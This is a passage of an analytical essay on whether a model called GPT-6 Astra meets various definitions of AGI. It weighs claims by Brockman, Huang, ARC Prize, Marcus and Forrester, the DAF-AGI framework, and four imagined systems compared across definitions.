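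Only GPT-4 and GPT-5 have psychometric scores. Todd expected a newer model, GPT-5.4, to do better in an agentic harness, especially on memory, though he doubted that it would reach 100% in every ability. But Hendrycks and colleagues treat most memory aids as workarounds, so a harness that keeps notes could improve the agent's memory without improving its score. Astra is much more likely to fail the psychometric definition than to meet it, because a shortfall in any one ability keeps the total below 100%. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, Astra loses what it learns during a run when the run ends.

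Todd reports that the 2025 update of "Levels of AGI" still placed current systems at Emerging, one level below Competent. He adds that models couldn't beat children at Pokémon and were worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished Pokémon FireRed, so it would be a mistake to apply his assessment to Opus 5 and Astra without new tests.

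Every "yes" comes from Chen and colleagues. They wrote about current systems in general, and their argument presumably applies to stronger ones too. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good benchmark results aren't enough for general intelligence. They point out that pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but that this doesn't show pigeons reason abstractly. They also describe an experiment in which models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but remained confident when the evidence was thin and people withheld judgment.

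The experiment is more useful than the pigeon example, because a broader test of behaviour would catch that kind of overconfidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that we have to look at the processes behind behaviour, which fits badly with the standard they want to restore. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose formula places no limits on how an agent works internally, for the original meaning of general intelligence. They also object that models depend on people to set up their tasks and correct their mistakes. That objection is weaker now that Astra has worked out unfamiliar games without instructions.

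### What Brockman and Huang claimed

The title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the claim about Astra to OpenAI. But The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term AGI. Greg Brockman used it at a press briefing before the launch. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun.

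In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for recognising that intelligence wasn't well defined and proposing a test instead, but he offered no test for his own claim. The Next Web reports that he used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which it describes as systems generally smarter than humans. The Charter instead defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra that might have shown whether it met that standard.

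Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, who thinks OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. It also quotes Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who strongly doubts that Astra can do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. Failing Walsh's test would count against a claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but it would matter less under the Charter, since little economically valuable work consists of things that eight-year-olds find trivial.

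Jensen Huang did not hedge in his post three days after the launch. He was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there and had an obvious interest in that description. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and in his post Huang looked forward to another 400,000 Nvidia chips.

Those interests don't make Huang's claim false, but his earlier definition of AGI gives a better reason to doubt it. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) recalls that in March Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. This definition implicitly depends on tools, since a company needs a bank account and contracts. Huang didn't mention it in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build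 such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until someone sees it happen. When Huang made an earlier claim about AGI in 2026, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity is even weaker evidence, because a product can become popular by doing one thing well.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

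Both claims pointed to Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize explicitly declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra generally met the efficiency requirement on these games. But success on them doesn't show that it can acquire any skill a human can, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people learn to do has neither. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.

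When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing Astra's result. For anyone who shares its view that an AGI should manage with the Standard harness, Astra's entry for skill acquisition changes from undecided to no. For anyone who regards retained reasoning as the model's own work, the entry stays undecided, because it is still unclear whether success at these games carries over to other skills.

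The AGI Society compared Astra with a broader range of tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including some for robots. It noted that Astra has not been tested on some proposed aspects of general intelligence. Its table used evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. If the proof survives independent checking, it will show what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not that Astra could have found the proof alone.

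### Marcus's ten tasks

Within hours of Huang's post, Gary Marcus replied that it offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester. But in a passage that gleem posted on a physics forum, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus says that Astra looks like a genuine advance and that he feels vindicated because it builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had campaigned for.

As a standard for AGI, Marcus referred to ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agree that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They describe the tasks in three groups:

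| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

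A system that could do all six tasks in the first two groups would still need to do two from the last group, so very few people, if any, would pass. The list is therefore much better for confirming that a system is general than for showing that it isn't. Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence, and a system could do fewer than eight tasks and still be more versatile than any person.

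Roytburg nevertheless treats the list as a test that Astra has failed, quoting the economist Basil Halperin's view that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". In Halperin's experiment, GPT-5.6 moved his old playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. That is a fair complaint about GPT-5.6's reliability, but it isn't evidence about Astra.

Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to develop the psychometric definition and then shifting to harder requirements. Some of the ten tasks are indeed closer to superintelligence, but the bet is older than the psychometric definition, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra. We mostly don't know how many of them Astra can do. Its ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task. But a clarification to the bet suggests testing a system on 20 mathematical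 papers and requiring it to succeed on all of them.

Forrester says AGI has arrived. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It now rates Astra as "competent AGI", the first of its four stages, which requires a system to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision. That is a much lower bar than the Competent level in "Levels of AGI", and it is hard to reconcile with "across domains" in Forrester's own definition. Forrester's wording suggests that Astra built tools during the run that scored 62.7%. Astra did build tools, but the evidence comes from ARC Prize's runs in the PRO-LONG harness. Forrester also sells companies advice on preparing for AGI.

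### Who decides which definition counts?

These arguments resemble one that J. E. Aguilera Briones analysed in June 2026, before Astra existed. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones proposes DAF-AGI, a framework for judging how well a definition could settle a public dispute. It rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether they can be tested, require breadth, are explicit about autonomy, specify the standard of comparison, and remain stable over time.

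Aguilera Briones wrote an example of a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and applied several kinds of definition to it.

| Kind of definition | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough and the system really does better |
| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers widely |
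| Levels of ability | No: the systems were only Emerging |
| Psychometric | No: severe gaps, especially in memory |
| Skill acquisition | No: weak results on unfamiliar puzzles |

A sixth position, that AGI has no single proper definition, does not settle whether the claim is true. The claim holds only under the performance-based definition, which had the worst ratings in the framework, with partial for testability and low for everything else. Its weakness is that the person making the claim can choose the tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stricter than it is, because Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require the system to match that adult in every ability.

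The result fits the later systems fairly well, since Chen and colleagues also judge performance and are the only ones to count Astra as AGI. But using performance as the criterion isn't enough to support the claim, because the tool-dependent definition also uses it and excludes Astra if the task list includes ordinary computer work and success is required at every task.

DAF-AGI isn't independent confirmation, because Aguilera Briones alone selected, grouped and rated the definitions, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same ratings. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, so the negative verdict on skill acquisition can't be applied to Astra without new evidence. None of the five criteria covers which tools a system may use, so a definition could do well on all five without settling whether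 to count Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

The framework also records who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, and who can declare that a system has met it. Aguilera Briones traces how these roles changed in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI apparently made the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration that it had. In April 2026, the companies dropped the AGI condition on payments, so whether OpenAI had reached AGI mattered much less.

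Two companies can renegotiate a contract when its definition of AGI stops suiting them, but a government that copies a company's definition into its regulations has no say in that negotiation. The company may later change the definition for its own reasons. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends that countries develop the expertise to challenge foreign definitions, even if they don't write their own. Aguilera Briones discloses a professional interest in this recommendation, which continues their own research on national control over algorithms.

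### Four possible systems

Many entries for existing systems are undecided because nobody has run the tests. Imagined systems avoid that problem because their abilities can be stipulated. Each of the four in the table is assumed to succeed reliably at the work it can do.

| Possible system | Tool-dependent | Psychometric | Skill acquisition | Levels of AGI | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
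| Weak model with a hand-built harness for every task | Only if each task may have its own harness | No | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Model that builds its own harness | Yes | Not if its memory is a notes file | Yes, if it learns as efficiently as people | Yes | Yes |
| Strong unaided reasoner that uses tools badly | No | Yes | Only if it can learn to use them | Depends on the tasks | Yes |
| Large group of cooperating agents | Yes, if one harness can run the group | Unclear | Depends on who organised it | Depends on what counts as one system | Unclear |

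The weak model might only be able to copy details into forms, while engineers have written a separate program for each of a thousand jobs. Customers who want those jobs done may be satisfied. But Chollet's measure treats the programs as knowledge that the engineers supplied, and Hendrycks and colleagues would test the model without them. Morris and colleagues can't object to how the system gets its results, but they expect it to learn new skills, and this one needs an engineer to write a program for each new job. Chen and colleagues have the most trouble excluding it, because its behaviour looks intelligent unless someone asks for a job outside the thousand.

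Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems and any system that is completely bespoke for one task, but they accept some tailoring, since nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. They suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, which comes to $10 million and nearly two years of labour over ten tasks. A skilled engineer can put a lot of understanding into a harness in ten weeks, so the judges would need to examine the harness as well as the result.

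Much of this disagreement disappears if a model builds its own harness. The same plain computer then serves as the harness for every task, and Chollet's measure counts the tools the model builds as something it learned, though any practice it needed would lower its score. The programs Astra wrote for the maze game in PRO-LONG are a small example of a model building its own tools.

If this model keeps what it learns in a file, the psychometric definition could still exclude it, though Hendrycks and colleagues would probably accept a trained adapter that stored the same facts. An employer would have little reason to prefer either method.

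The strong unaided reasoner, by contrast, solves research problems in text and remembers what it reads, but opens the wrong files and misreads error messages when it has a computer. Chen and colleagues would count it as AGI, since they don't require tool use. Hendrycks and colleagues could give it 100%, because tool use isn't one of their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues include tool use in their ten-part list, so their profile of it could show a serious weakness. It clearly fails the tool-dependent definition, since it would do most office jobs badly.

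Under ARC Prize's definition, which is based on skill acquisition, the answer depends on how the model performs after practice. A mathematician who has never seen a spreadsheet can learn to use one in an afternoon. If the model learns as quickly, its current clumsiness doesn't matter much. If it still opens the wrong files after a month, it lacks a skill that people can acquire, and it fails the definition however good it is at mathematics.

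It is hard to decide what to test when the system is a large group of agents. Legg and Hutter's formula can be applied to the group as one agent, and under the tool-dependent definition, the software that passes messages between members can count as the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated adult. A group of specialist agents might get full marks in all ten abilities even though none of its members could. A group of people might do the same, and nobody would count them as one exceptionally gifted adult, so a human team would be the fairer comparison.

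To cooperate, agents also have to do more than forward each request to the right specialist. If the budget for a conference dinner falls, the agent in charge of catering has to change the menu while still accounting for the allergies that another agent recorded. A group that can do this is more like a single system than a collection of separate chatbots. The Navier–Stokes proof is a borderline case, because one model apparently found it and another checked it. The whole result could count as the work of a group made up of both models, but not of Astra alone.

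A group can also cross a reliability threshold without any of its members improving. If 13 agents each have an 80% chance of choosing the right answer, make independent errors, and decide by majority vote, the group is right about 99% of the time. If the agents are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the group stays at 80%. Voting also doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as paying a deposit on the wrong hall.

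For skill acquisition, a group of agents deserves credit for its division of labour if the agents worked it out themselves after receiving the task. If an engineer studied conferences and gave each agent a role, the developers supplied that division of labour.
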